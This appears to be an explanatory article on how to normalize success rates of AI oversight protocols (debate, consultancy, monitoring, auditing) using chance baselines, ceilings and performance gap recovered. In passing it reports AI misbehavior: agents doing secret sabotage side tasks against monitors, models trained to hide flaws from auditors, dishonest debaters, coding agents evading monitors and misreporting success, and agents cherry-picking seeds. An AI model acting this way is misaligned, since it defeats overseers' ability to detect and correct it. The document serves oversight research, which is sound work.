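# Chance baselines and metric normalization when comparing AI oversight protocols

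## Oversight protocols and the success rates they report

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which a person or an AI model checks the work of another AI model, often a stronger one. Researchers usually test a protocol on cases where they already know the truth, and count how often the overseer gets it right. The resulting success rate might be 84% of questions for one protocol and 58% of investigations for another. These percentages usually can't be compared directly, because blind guessing would get half the answers right on some tests and almost none on others. The tests also differ in how many bad cases they contain, whether the overseer may decline to answer, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A chance baseline is the score that blind guessing would get. Normalizing a metric means restating it relative to such a baseline, so that scores from different tests are on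 a common scale.

Developers need such protocols because of how they train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the model for answers they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe three kinds of task. People can do some tasks themselves, such as classifying an image. They can't do others but can recognize success, as with a robot doing a backflip. RLHF breaks down on the third kind, where the behavior is too hard to follow without help or the answer has a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. Raters who miss the flaw reward it, and Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that RLHF will then train models merely to sound truthful. Kenton, Siegel and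 colleagues (2024) argue in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that if developers are to keep using human feedback, it has to stay accurate even after AI systems pass expert level.

Overseers may also have too much material to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left behind about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on having AI models do much of the reading, and still doubted whether the models' reports were truthful. Using the most capable model available doesn't remove the doubt, since that may be the model under suspicion. Much of the research on this problem, known as scalable oversight, therefore concerns overseers that are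 weaker than the system they check but easier to trust.

### Four protocols

In debate, two AI agents argue for opposing answers before a judge, who picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed it on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In their example, a person asks where to go on vacation, and one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first agent objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this one line of objection and reply down to a point that the judge can assess, without surveying every destination.

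Michael and colleagues tested debate with people in all the roles, most of them from New York University's debate team. Only the debaters could read the science fiction story being discussed. One defended the right answer to a question about the story and the other defended a wrong one, and both could show the judge short verbatim quotes. The judge chose when to stop and stated a probability for each answer. A debate counted as a success if the judge ended up favoring the right answer, which happened 84% of the time.

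In consultancy, a single agent, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge questions it before deciding. Success again means that the judge reaches the right answer. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. Their consultant defended the right answer in half of the sessions and the wrong one in the rest, and their judges were right 74% of the time. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which the rater faces one expert who can't be trusted. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), everyday chatbot use has the same structure, since the user reads one model's answer and decides whether to accept it.

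The size of debate's advantage over consultancy is less settled than the gap between 84% and 74% suggests. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with the language model GPT-4, they found no difference between the two protocols. Kenton and colleagues used AI models in every role and found debate ahead on all nine of their tasks. Their consultant, again, had to defend the wrong answer half the time, but in other versions the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to comparing the two protocols by judge accuracy, partly because the figure for consultancy depends on what one assumes about that choice.

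Debate and consultancy deal with a model's answers to questions, while the other two protocols, auditing and monitoring, deal with its conduct. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes developers auditing models before deployment and monitoring them during use. The institute interviewed 25 experts and concluded that current techniques largely work well on today's systems but rest on foundations that are likely to erode.

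A monitor is a model or a person that reads the transcripts of an agent's work and flags bad behavior. AI companies and governments already use AI models for this, as METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes. METR gave agents a main task, such as looking up a vote count in an Austrian election, and a secret side task, such as installing a software package with a known security hole. The monitor saw the main task and the transcript, but not the instructions for the side task. It returned a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that the run deserved a flag, and METR set the threshold so that 5% of innocent runs would get one. Success was a flag on a run in which the agent had completed its side task. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, monitors caught 52% of such runs on average when they saw only the agent's outputs, and 80% when they could also read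 its reasoning. (The summary in METR's post puts the gain at over 50 percentage points. The two rates differ by 28 points, which is 54% of 52, so the summary probably confuses percentage points with percent.)

In an audit, an investigator examines a whole model, knowing that something may be wrong with it but not what, and tries to name the flaw. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and extra training not to confess it. An AI investigator chatted with each model, sometimes with additional tools, and then submitted ten predictions. A second AI model judged the audit a success if any of the ten captured the hidden behavior. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat access alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which uses a helper model to write many varied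 text openings for the suspect model to continue.

Researchers put success rates from such different procedures side by side. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop a misbehaving opponent. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, and estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability, using a chain of overseers that each vet the next, stronger one. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in computer code and 9.4% for a wargame about an AI trying to escape.

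Debate's success rate is 51.7% and code inspection's is 10.0%, but this doesn't establish that debate is five times as good a safeguard. Some of the difference must come from the protocols' rules, and the percentages alone don't show how much. The debate judge picks one of two sides. In Mafia, five villagers have to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them. The code inspector wins whenever the saboteur fails to write a working backdoor, even if the inspector noticed nothing. In the wargame, a narrator model decides at the end whether the AI escaped.

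### Verdicts against the truth

The usual vocabulary for success rates comes from medical testing, where researchers tabulate test results against whether each patient has the disease. The same table works for a monitor. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a monitor reads 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain bad behavior. It flags 80 of the bad ones and, by mistake, 45 of the good ones.

| | Truly bad | Truly good | Total |
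|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (hits) | 45 (false alarms) | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 (misses) | 855 (correct passes) | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Six rates follow from these cells.

| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, π | share of all cases that are truly bad | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are correct | (80 + 855) / 1,000 | 93.5% |
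| Hit rate (sensitivity, true positive rate) | share of bad cases that the monitor flags | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| False-alarm rate (false positive rate) | share of good cases that the monitor flags | 45 / 900 | 5% |
| Specificity | share of good cases that the monitor leaves alone | 855 / 900 | 95% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | share of flagged cases that are truly bad | 80 / 125 | 64% |

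So one could truthfully describe this monitor as 93.5%, 80% or 64% successful. Hit rate and precision are the easiest to confuse, because both have the 80 hits as their numerator. The hit rate is the share of all bad transcripts that the monitor flags, which a developer can use to judge how much bad behavior it catches. Someone who has to follow up on a flag needs the precision, which is the share of all flags that are real. Here more than a third of the flags are false, although the monitor flags only one good transcript in twenty.

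The rates also differ in whether they change with the mix of cases. Hit rate, false-alarm rate and specificity each use a single column of the first table, so doubling the number of good transcripts would not change them, provided that the new transcripts are no harder to read than the old. Accuracy and precision would change because they use both columns. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* makes the same distinction, describing sensitivity and specificity as generally stable for a given test and predictive values as varying with prevalence.

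Experimenters set the prevalence in their own experiments. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* stresses this for clinical studies, where researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to enroll, and it applies at least as strongly to AI oversight. If a consultant defends the wrong answer in half of the sessions, prevalence is fixed at 50%. It can be far lower in real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitors in around 2% of them and severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2%.

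Some protocols fill only part of the table. In a debate between one right and one wrong answer, every case contains both, so there are no separate columns for good and bad cases, and the natural metric is accuracy. In AuditBench, every model has a hidden behavior, so the column for good cases is empty. The success rate therefore resembles a hit rate with no corresponding false-alarm rate.

Debate fits the table when the judge has to accept or reject a single proposed answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used this form in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, with one model proposing a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic free to agree or disagree. Adding the critic helped in three of their five model pairings. In those three, judges endorsed wrong answers less often than under consultancy, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as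 often. A single accuracy figure would have hidden that the gain came only from endorsing fewer wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues avoid accuracy for a related reason, which is that it rewards judges who default to one verdict, and they use one of several measures that compensate for this. They call the endorsement of a wrong answer a false positive because they treat acceptance as the positive verdict. The table above treats a flag as the positive verdict, so it counts the same mistake as a miss.

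### Four reports of 80%

Four hypothetical teams have each tested one protocol, and each team's report gives 80% as its headline figure.

- The debate team's judge picks the right one of two answers 80% of the time. A reader would also need to know what the same judge scores without hearing the debate, and what a fully informed expert scores on the same questions.
- The consultancy team's judge is right in 80% of sessions. Missing here is how often the consultant was defending the right answer in the first place, and whether the team left out sessions in which the judge declined to decide.
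- The monitoring team's monitor flags 80% of bad transcripts, with false alarms on 5% of good ones, exactly like the monitor in the table. The team hasn't said how common bad transcripts will be where the monitor goes to work, or how much a miss costs compared with a false alarm.
- The audit team names the hidden flaw in 8 of 10 models. What the figure lacks is the number of guesses the team had for each model, how loosely the grader matched a guess to the truth, and how often the team would have "found" a flaw in a model that had none.

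## Guessing floors and ceilings in forced-choice tests

In a forced-choice test, the judge must pick one of the answers offered. The hypothetical debate team that reported 80% used this kind of test. The test's chance baseline, or guessing floor, is the score of an overseer that uses no information about the case. An overseer can guess without that information in several ways, and they don't all earn the same score.

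The simplest guessing strategy is to pick at random. If a question has k options and one of them is right, a random pick succeeds with probability 1/k, which is 50% for two options, 25% for four and 10% for ten. This holds even if some options are correct more often than others, because the guesser picks them all equally often.

If questions share the same answer options, a guesser may score higher by always choosing the most common correct answer than by guessing at random. If "yes" is correct for 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, tossing a coin scores 50% on average, but always answering "yes" scores 70%.

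A guesser can also always pick the same position, such as the first answer. The guesser's score is then the share of questions with the right answer in that position. Shuffling the answers brings that share close to 1/k, though rarely exactly to it in a small test. With 50 two-option questions, a random shuffle puts 28 or more of the right answers in the same position about half the time, and a judge who always picked that position would score at least 56%. Experimenters can remove the problem by running every question in both orders, since a judge who always picks the same position is then right in exactly one of the two runs.

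The floor to use is the highest one that an uninformed overseer could actually reach. For the yes-or-no questions above, that is 70%.

### The correction for guessing

The usual correction comes from a simple model of the judge. On a share p of the questions, the judge knows the answer and gives it. On the rest, the judge guesses and is right with a probability equal to the floor, c. The expected score s is then

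s = p + (1 − p) × c

Subtracting c from both sides gives s − c = p × (1 − c), and so

p = (s − c) / (1 − c)

The numerator is the judge's score minus the floor, and the denominator is the highest possible score minus the floor. A guesser's corrected score is 0 on average and a perfect judge's is 1.

For the debate team's 80% with two options, the formula gives (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. This matches a judge who knows 60 answers out of 100 and tosses a coin for the other 40, getting about 20 of those right for a total of about 80. The same 80% would give a different result on a test with a different number of options.

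| Test | Floor | Corrected value of an 80% score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten options | 10% | 0.78 |
| Four options | 25% | 0.73 |
| Two options, equally often right | 50% | 0.60 |
| Two options, one of them right 70% of the time | 70% | 0.33 |

Guessing would have earned 50% under both protocols in the human experiments of Michael and colleagues, so the correction turns 84% for debate into 0.68 and 74% for consultancy into 0.48. Debate stays ahead because the correction can't reorder protocols that have the same floor. The gap doubles on the new scale, but the sampling error doubles too, so the result is no more statistically secure. The correction is more useful for interpreting the estimate by Engels and colleagues that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time against a much stronger opponent. A judge who tossed a coin would side with the honest debater half the time, so 51.7% becomes only 0.03.

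Many other measures have this form. Cohen's kappa uses the agreement that two raters would reach by chance as c. Exam boards that deduct points for wrong answers apply the same correction question by question. AI researchers also use chance-corrected scores. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses them in analyzing how long a task the model can manage without writing out its reasoning.

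### Partial knowledge

The formula assumes that the judge either knows an answer or has no idea, but real judges mostly have partial knowledge. A judge who can always rule out two wrong options out of four, and then guesses between the other two, scores 50%. The formula returns 0.33, as if the judge knew a third of the answers and nothing about the rest, when the judge actually has partial knowledge of every question.

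On 100 two-option questions, a judge who knows 60 answers and guesses the other 40 scores 80% on average, as does a judge who has an 80% chance of being right on each question. The corrected score is 0.6 for both. But the first judge could identify 60 answers that are certain to be right, while the second could not be certain of any.

Partial knowledge also undermines comparisons between tests with different numbers of options, which many people use the correction to make. Suppose a judge gets a noisy impression of how plausible each option is and picks the most plausible. If the impressions are normally distributed, with the right answer one standard deviation above the wrong ones on average, the judge will be right 76% of the time with two options and 55% of the time with four. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 0.52 and 0.40. The judge is equally perceptive in both tests, so the number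 of options alone produces the difference. Corrected scores are safest to compare when the tests have the same format. Across formats, a difference of about 0.1 may not reflect any difference in ability.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates an ability for each test-taker and properties such as difficulty for each question, without splitting answers into known and guessed. Some versions also estimate a separate guessing floor for each question. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fits such models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Oversight experiments would currently struggle to do the same because they usually have only a handful of judges.

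The know-or-guess model also leaves out judges who are confidently wrong. This is a serious omission in debate, where one of the two debaters is trying to convince the judge of the wrong answer. If the dishonest debater is persuasive enough, the judge can score below chance, which makes the corrected score negative.

### Two answers instead of the whole list

The guessing floor can also change during a comparison. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested an alternative to debate that borrows from human mediation. Two strong models, the consultants, start with different answers to a question. In debate, each defends its own answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the consultants work together to find the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on, and either may switch to the other's answer after each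 exchange. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the transcript and gives the verdict.

Jiang and colleagues compared both protocols with two baselines. In the first, the judge saw only the question and its answer options. In the second, called double consultancy, the judge read separate arguments from both consultants, who didn't respond to each other. The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which are expert-level multiple-choice benchmarks. One pair of consultants was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

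The researchers kept only the 620 questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was right at the start. On these, the unaided judge averaged 19.6%, debate 49.2%, double consultancy 57.0% and disagreement resolution 62.1%.

Every protocol scored far above the unaided judge, even debate by almost 30 points, but the unaided judge had a lower chance baseline because it chose from the full list of options. On GPQA, whose questions have four options, unaided judges scored between 22.8% and 26.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the other conditions, the judge chose between two proposed answers, and the filter ensured that one was always right, so guessing would have averaged 50%. Jiang and colleagues make the same assumption in their theoretical analysis, where a judge with no ability picks the right answer half the time. Measured from that 50% baseline, debate's entire gain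 disappears.

Always siding with the better consultant is an even better policy that also ignores the arguments. Claude was right more often than GPT-4o on all three benchmarks, and Kimi more often than GLM. This policy would have scored 64.6% on average, higher than any of the protocols. The table gives scores corrected for each floor, calculated from the published averages.

| | Accuracy | Corrected, floor 50% | Corrected, floor 64.6% |
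|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 49.2% | −0.02 | −0.44 |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% | 0.14 | −0.21 |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% | 0.24 | −0.07 |
| Always following the better consultant | 64.6% | 0.29 | 0 |

It's debatable whether 64.6% is a fair floor. The judges couldn't follow this policy because they didn't know which consultant was which. Whoever runs the protocol does know, and could use a set of questions with known answers to find out which consultant is more reliable. For that person, the protocol is worth running only if it beats 64.6%.

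Jiang and colleagues have a good reply. They repeated the experiment on a subset in which each consultant was right about half the time, which brings the better-consultant policy back down to about 50%. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations of benchmark, consultants and judge. Across all 12, disagreement resolution averaged 58.8% and debate 42.4%. On GPQA, disagreement resolution scored between 66.0% and 76.5%, well above any floor. So the consultants do often work out who is right, and the protocol's advantage over debate isn't just a by-product of one consultant being stronger. The one exception was Humanity's Last Exam with GPT-4o and Claude as consultants and Gemma-3-4B as judge, where debate got 36.7% and disagreement resolution 34.4%. With GPT-4o-mini judging the same pair on that benchmark, disagreement resolution beat debate but still got only 35.9%. There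 the two consultants usually settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap.

The judge had very little effect on these results. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the consultants ended in agreement on 607 of 619 questions. It adopted the agreed answer in 363 of 365 cases with one pair and in 242 of 242 with the other. A program that returned whatever the consultants agreed on would have scored almost the same. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol is largely insensitive to the judge, and count this as a strength when judges are weak. They also assume that the consultants follow their instructions in good faith, and accept that dishonest models would be a problem for both protocols. That assumption matters a great deal for oversight, because two dishonest models could agree on a wrong answer and this judge, going by its record, would almost certainly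 accept it. The 62.1% is best read as the accuracy of two cooperative models after discussion, with a judge that accepts their agreed answer.

The filter also limits how far these numbers apply to real use. An overseer outside the laboratory wouldn't know that exactly one of the two answers was right. When both are wrong, a judge who picks between them scores zero under any protocol, so the floor in real use would be below 50%.

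Debate fell below the 50% floor in seven of the 12 combinations in the main experiment, and in one of them it scored only 32.6% on 80 questions. That is about three standard errors below 50%, which is too far to attribute to chance. The judges may have found the wrong side more persuasive, or may sometimes have given an answer that neither debater was defending. If they often gave such answers, 50% was too high a floor for them.

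### Ceilings

So far the top of the scale has been a perfect score. On many questions nobody gets a perfect score, because the evidence is ambiguous or because the answer key is itself a matter of opinion. It then makes sense to rescale between the floor and a ceiling, which is the best score attainable in practice:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a ceiling of 100%, this formula reduces to the correction for guessing. If fully informed experts scored 95% on the debate team's questions, the team's 80% would normalize to (80 − 50) / (95 − 50) = 0.67.

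The ceiling is much lower in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). The benchmark tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, a skill developers would need from AI if they handed it some of that research. A model sees two proposals and must pick the one an experienced researcher preferred. There is no independent fact about which is better, so the answer key consists of human judgments. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers rated each group of proposals independently, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also capped how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

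The ceiling is 77%, the rate at which the scores of researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with the preferences used as the key. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the key 60% of the time. Guessing would agree 50% of the time, so the model's rescaled score is (60 − 50) / (77 − 50) = 0.37, a bit more than a third of the way from guessing to expert agreement.

Fable 5's rescaled score is very uncertain. With only 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues put the confidence interval for each model at about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5's runs from about 50% to 70%, or from 0 to 0.74 when rescaled. The ceiling is also an estimate. A stricter comparison, using only pairs of proposals that a single other researcher had rated, gave 83% agreement but covered just 50 of the pairs. With that ceiling, Fable 5's rescaled score is 0.30.

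The ceiling also depends on which pairs the researchers keep. Baig and colleagues found that their researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and without any filter for confidence, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 68% for strongly confident judgments after discussion. If they had built the benchmark from the raw preferences, the floor and ceiling would have been three points apart, and a model that scored 55% by luck would have had a rescaled score of 1.67.

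A judge could score above 77%, which is only the rate at which one fallible expert agrees with another. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, every expert spots it with the same probability a, and experts err independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability a² + (1 − a)². Setting this equal to 0.77 gives an a of about 0.87. A judge who always recognized the better proposal would then match the key about 87% of the time, ten points above the rate at which experts agree.

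AI models have already passed expert baselines on related tasks. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models design and interpret experiments on eight machine learning problems, using the best attempt by a human expert on each problem as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A rescaled score above 1 therefore isn't necessarily an error when the ceiling is an expert baseline.

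### Scores below chance

The weakest models on TASTE agreed with the researchers only about 41% of the time, a rescaled score of −0.33. Random guessing could produce a score this low, even though it is below 50%. A coin-flipper judging 92 pairs has a standard error of 5.2 points, and about one coin-flipper in 17 would score 41% or less. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, so we should expect at least one result this low even if all of them were guessing.

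Fable 5's lead is also less impressive than it looks, because the best of 19 independent coin-flippers would reach 60% about half the time. But there is other evidence that the lead is real. Fable 5 scored 48% at low reasoning effort and 60% at maximum effort, and it improved by the same amount in a harder version of the test where it saw one proposal at a time.

A model needs information about the items to score far below the floor, because guessing would leave it near the floor. TASTE contains a probable example. Of its 92 pairs, 74 combine proposals written in response to different prompts, and Fable 5 scored 69% on these. In the other 18, both proposals answered the same prompt. Fable 5 scored 60% overall, so it must have got only about a quarter of those 18 right, if both figures come from the same runs. Baig and colleagues found that on same-prompt pairs, models gave too much weight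 to how well a proposal answered the prompt, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. Removing the prompt raised the models' scores on these pairs by 17 points, so they were evidently responding to something real in the proposals that the researchers didn't value.

In a two-option test, reversing the verdicts could, in principle, turn a below-chance score of 25% into 75%. This is risky with an AI judge unless the cause of the low score is known, because the error may disappear or change direction on new material. The negative normalized score is still worth reporting unchanged, because rounding negative scores up to zero before averaging makes a group of pure guessers appear to have some skill.

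Baig and colleagues also tested for position bias and found that reversing the order of the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points. They averaged over both orders, which keeps the guessing floor at 50%, but the models with the largest shifts still tended to do worse.

### Performance gap recovered

The floor doesn't have to be a guesser. In research on weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model labels examples, a stronger model learns from those labels, and the question is how much of the stronger model's ability survives its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues worked on this problem in 2023, and researchers in the area measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

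PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Here the floor is the weak teacher's score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used PGR to compare human researchers with AI agents. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a best PGR of 0.23. A team of nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days. Some of the agents' lead may be due to selection, since they could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues report that agents cherry-picked random seeds.

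They also chose their two models partly because the gap between them was substantial. The gap is the denominator of PGR, so when it is small, a small error in any of the three scores changes the result a lot. In the following hypothetical experiments, the PGR is always 0.75.

| Weak teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR | PGR if the student's score is off by one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
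| 76% | 79% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| 78% | 79.5% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.25 to 1.25 |

An error of one point is common, since a score near 80% on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The teacher's score and the ceiling also have errors. If the true gap is two points, these errors could easily put the measured ceiling below the floor, which reverses the sign of the result.

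Averaging PGR over several datasets can make this worse. Suppose a student recovers 15 points of a 20-point gap on one dataset and ends up one point below its teacher on another, where the gap is two points. The PGRs are 0.75 and −0.5, which average to 0.13. Across both datasets, though, the student recovered 14 of 22 points, or 0.64. The average is lower because each point on the small-gap dataset affects it ten times as much as a point on the other.

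When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, they reported the result in percentage points rather than as a PGR. The improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. That would be a PGR of 0.05 if the gap were ten points and 0.5 if it were one.

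## Baselines that depend on the protocol: the naive judge and the consultant

Debate experiments also often use an actual overseer, rather than random guessing, as the baseline. Researchers test the same kind of judge on the same kind of question under a simpler procedure, called a comparison arm, and report how much better debate does. The difference depends heavily on which comparison arm they choose.

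In the most basic arm, a naive judge sees the question and the possible answers and gets no help. The judge may already know the answer or find one option more plausible, so this isn't the same as guessing. The other arms are forms of consultancy. In random consultancy, the consultant defends an answer chosen by coin flip. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. In double consultancy, two consultants argue separately for opposing answers.

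| Comparison arm | What the judge hears | What debate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Naive judge | Nothing | Adds expert information, both sides of the case, and rebuttals |
| Random consultancy | One side, which is wrong half the time | Adds the other side and rebuttals |
| Double consultancy | Both sides, separately | Adds rebuttals |
| Open consultancy | The side the consultant prefers | Adds the other side and rebuttals, but hides which side the expert prefers |

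Double consultancy is the strictest test of whether the exchange between debaters is useful. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was the strongest baseline in the study by Arnesen and colleagues that introduced it. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, it beat debate, so the rebuttals there may have done more harm than good.

### What a judge scores by always agreeing

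Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that the consultant argues for the right one in a share h of sessions. The judge accepts true claims at rate a and false claims at rate b. There are two ways for the judge to be right. One is to accept a true claim, which happens in a share h × a of sessions. The other is to reject a false claim and so choose the other answer, which happens in a share (1 − h) × (1 − b). Adding them gives

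accuracy = h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − b)

A judge who always agrees has a = b = 1 and scores exactly h. A judge who always disagrees scores 1 − h. If the coin is fair, h is 0.5 and the formula reduces to

accuracy = 0.5 + (a − b) / 2

Accuracy then depends only on how much more often the judge accepts true claims than false ones, and agreeing with everything earns 50%.

The hypothetical consultancy team reported 80% without saying how often its consultant was right. If h was 0.5, then a − b must be 0.6, so the judge could clearly tell true claims from false ones, for example by accepting 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. If h was 0.8, a judge who accepted every claim would also have scored 80%, but so would one who accepted 85% of true claims and 40% of false ones. A reader would then need a and b separately to know whether the judge could tell true claims from false ones.

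The formula also shows when a judge is no longer worth using, if accuracy is all that matters. A judge beats automatic agreement only if it rejects more falsehoods than truths. When h is 0.8, the judge with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 scores 86%, compared with 80% for automatic agreement. When h is 0.9, the same judge scores 88%, and automatic agreement scores 90%.

Recchia and colleagues argue that oversight protocols should have to beat this kind of deference, and tested two simple protocols on people. In one study, 192 participants answered hard questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. The participants knew that GPT-4 was usually right. Half of them first read its arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate on the questions it got wrong but gave no overall advantage.

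### Three experiments with consultants

When Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, they assigned the consultant's answer by coin flip, partly so that judges would start at 50% in both consultancy and debate. The judges hadn't read the stories, and in 91% of debates their first estimate was between 45% and 55%, so a separate naive-judge arm would have added little.

The overall 74% accuracy for consultancy combines very different results for honest and dishonest consultants. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, so b was 0.40. If half the sessions were honest, the overall average implies that a was about 0.88. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right in 74% of honest sessions and 87% of dishonest ones, so a was 0.74 and b only 0.13. Judges recognized GPT-4's lies more easily than its true claims because it argued so badly for wrong answers. The last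 two columns of the table apply the formula to these rates.

| Consultant | a | b | Accuracy if h = 0.5 | Accuracy if h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.88 | 0.40 | 74% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 80% | 75% |

Michael and colleagues concluded that consultancy gets worse as consultants become more skilled. At these rates, that is true only if the consultant is right less than about two thirds of the time. Above that, judges are more accurate with the more persuasive human consultants, because they accept more of the consultants' true claims. At h = 0.9, judges in both rows still score below the 90% they would get by always agreeing.

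In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions from the same collection of stories, with AI models as the experts and both people and AI models as judges. They ran every AI consultancy twice, once for each answer, which fixes h at 0.5. They also included a naive arm and one in which the judge had the whole story. Their human figure for the whole-story arm comes from an earlier study with different readers.

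| Judge | Naive | Random consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

Debate gained 28 points over the naive judge baseline with both human and AI judges. Consultancy gained 18 points with human judges but only 6 with AI judges. Debate's lead over consultancy is therefore 10 points with human judges and 22 with AI judges, and the whole difference comes from the AI judges' smaller gain under consultancy.

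In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who led the earlier human experiments, says that the AI judge in this study believed the consultant around 90% of the time. Combined with an accuracy of 54%, that gives a rough a of 0.94 and b of 0.86, so the judge could hardly tell true from false. If the consultant had instead defended whichever answer it thought right, and had been right 92.5% of the time, like the AI judge with the whole story, the formula would give an accuracy of about 88%. That is 12 points higher than debate, even though the judge would be just as gullible as before.

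Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of consultancy. When the consultant chose its own answer, it was right on 88% of questions about an article that the judge couldn't see, 84% of text questions with no hidden article, and 71% of questions with images. In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. A judge who is equally likely to agree with right and wrong answers can't score higher than the consultant if the consultant is right at least half the time, so automatic agreement would have done at least as well.

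Kenton and colleagues also tested open debate, in which one debater picks its side and the other must oppose it. Judges were somewhat less accurate than in open consultancy when the first debater picked the right answer, and much more accurate when it picked the wrong one. On the questions with a hidden article, judges were still more accurate overall in open consultancy, because wrong picks were rare. They care most about the wrong picks, since a judge who misses them would train the model to repeat its mistakes.

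For open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues reused the random consultancy sessions in which the consultant happened to be defending the answer it would have chosen. Judges did worse on false claims in these sessions than in random consultancy as a whole. Kenton and colleagues suspect that these questions were harder, since the consultant had got them wrong too. So b tends to rise when the consultant chooses, and the formula will give slightly optimistic predictions for open consultancy if it uses rates from random consultancy.

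### Information and argument

A judge in a debate about a story learns things from the story that the naive judge never sees. Debate's 28-point gain in the experiment by Khan and colleagues therefore combines the effect of this extra information with the benefit of hearing experts argue.

Kenton and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of debate itself from the effect of the information debaters give the judge. On questions with a hidden article, debate beat the naive judge with every judge model except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but every judge did even better when it read the article. On text questions with no article, debaters could offer only their own knowledge and reasoning, and most of the gain disappeared. GPT-3.5 did significantly better as a judge with debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also the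 debater model, did worse. Much of debate's advantage over a naive judge in the story experiments therefore probably comes from the information debaters provide.

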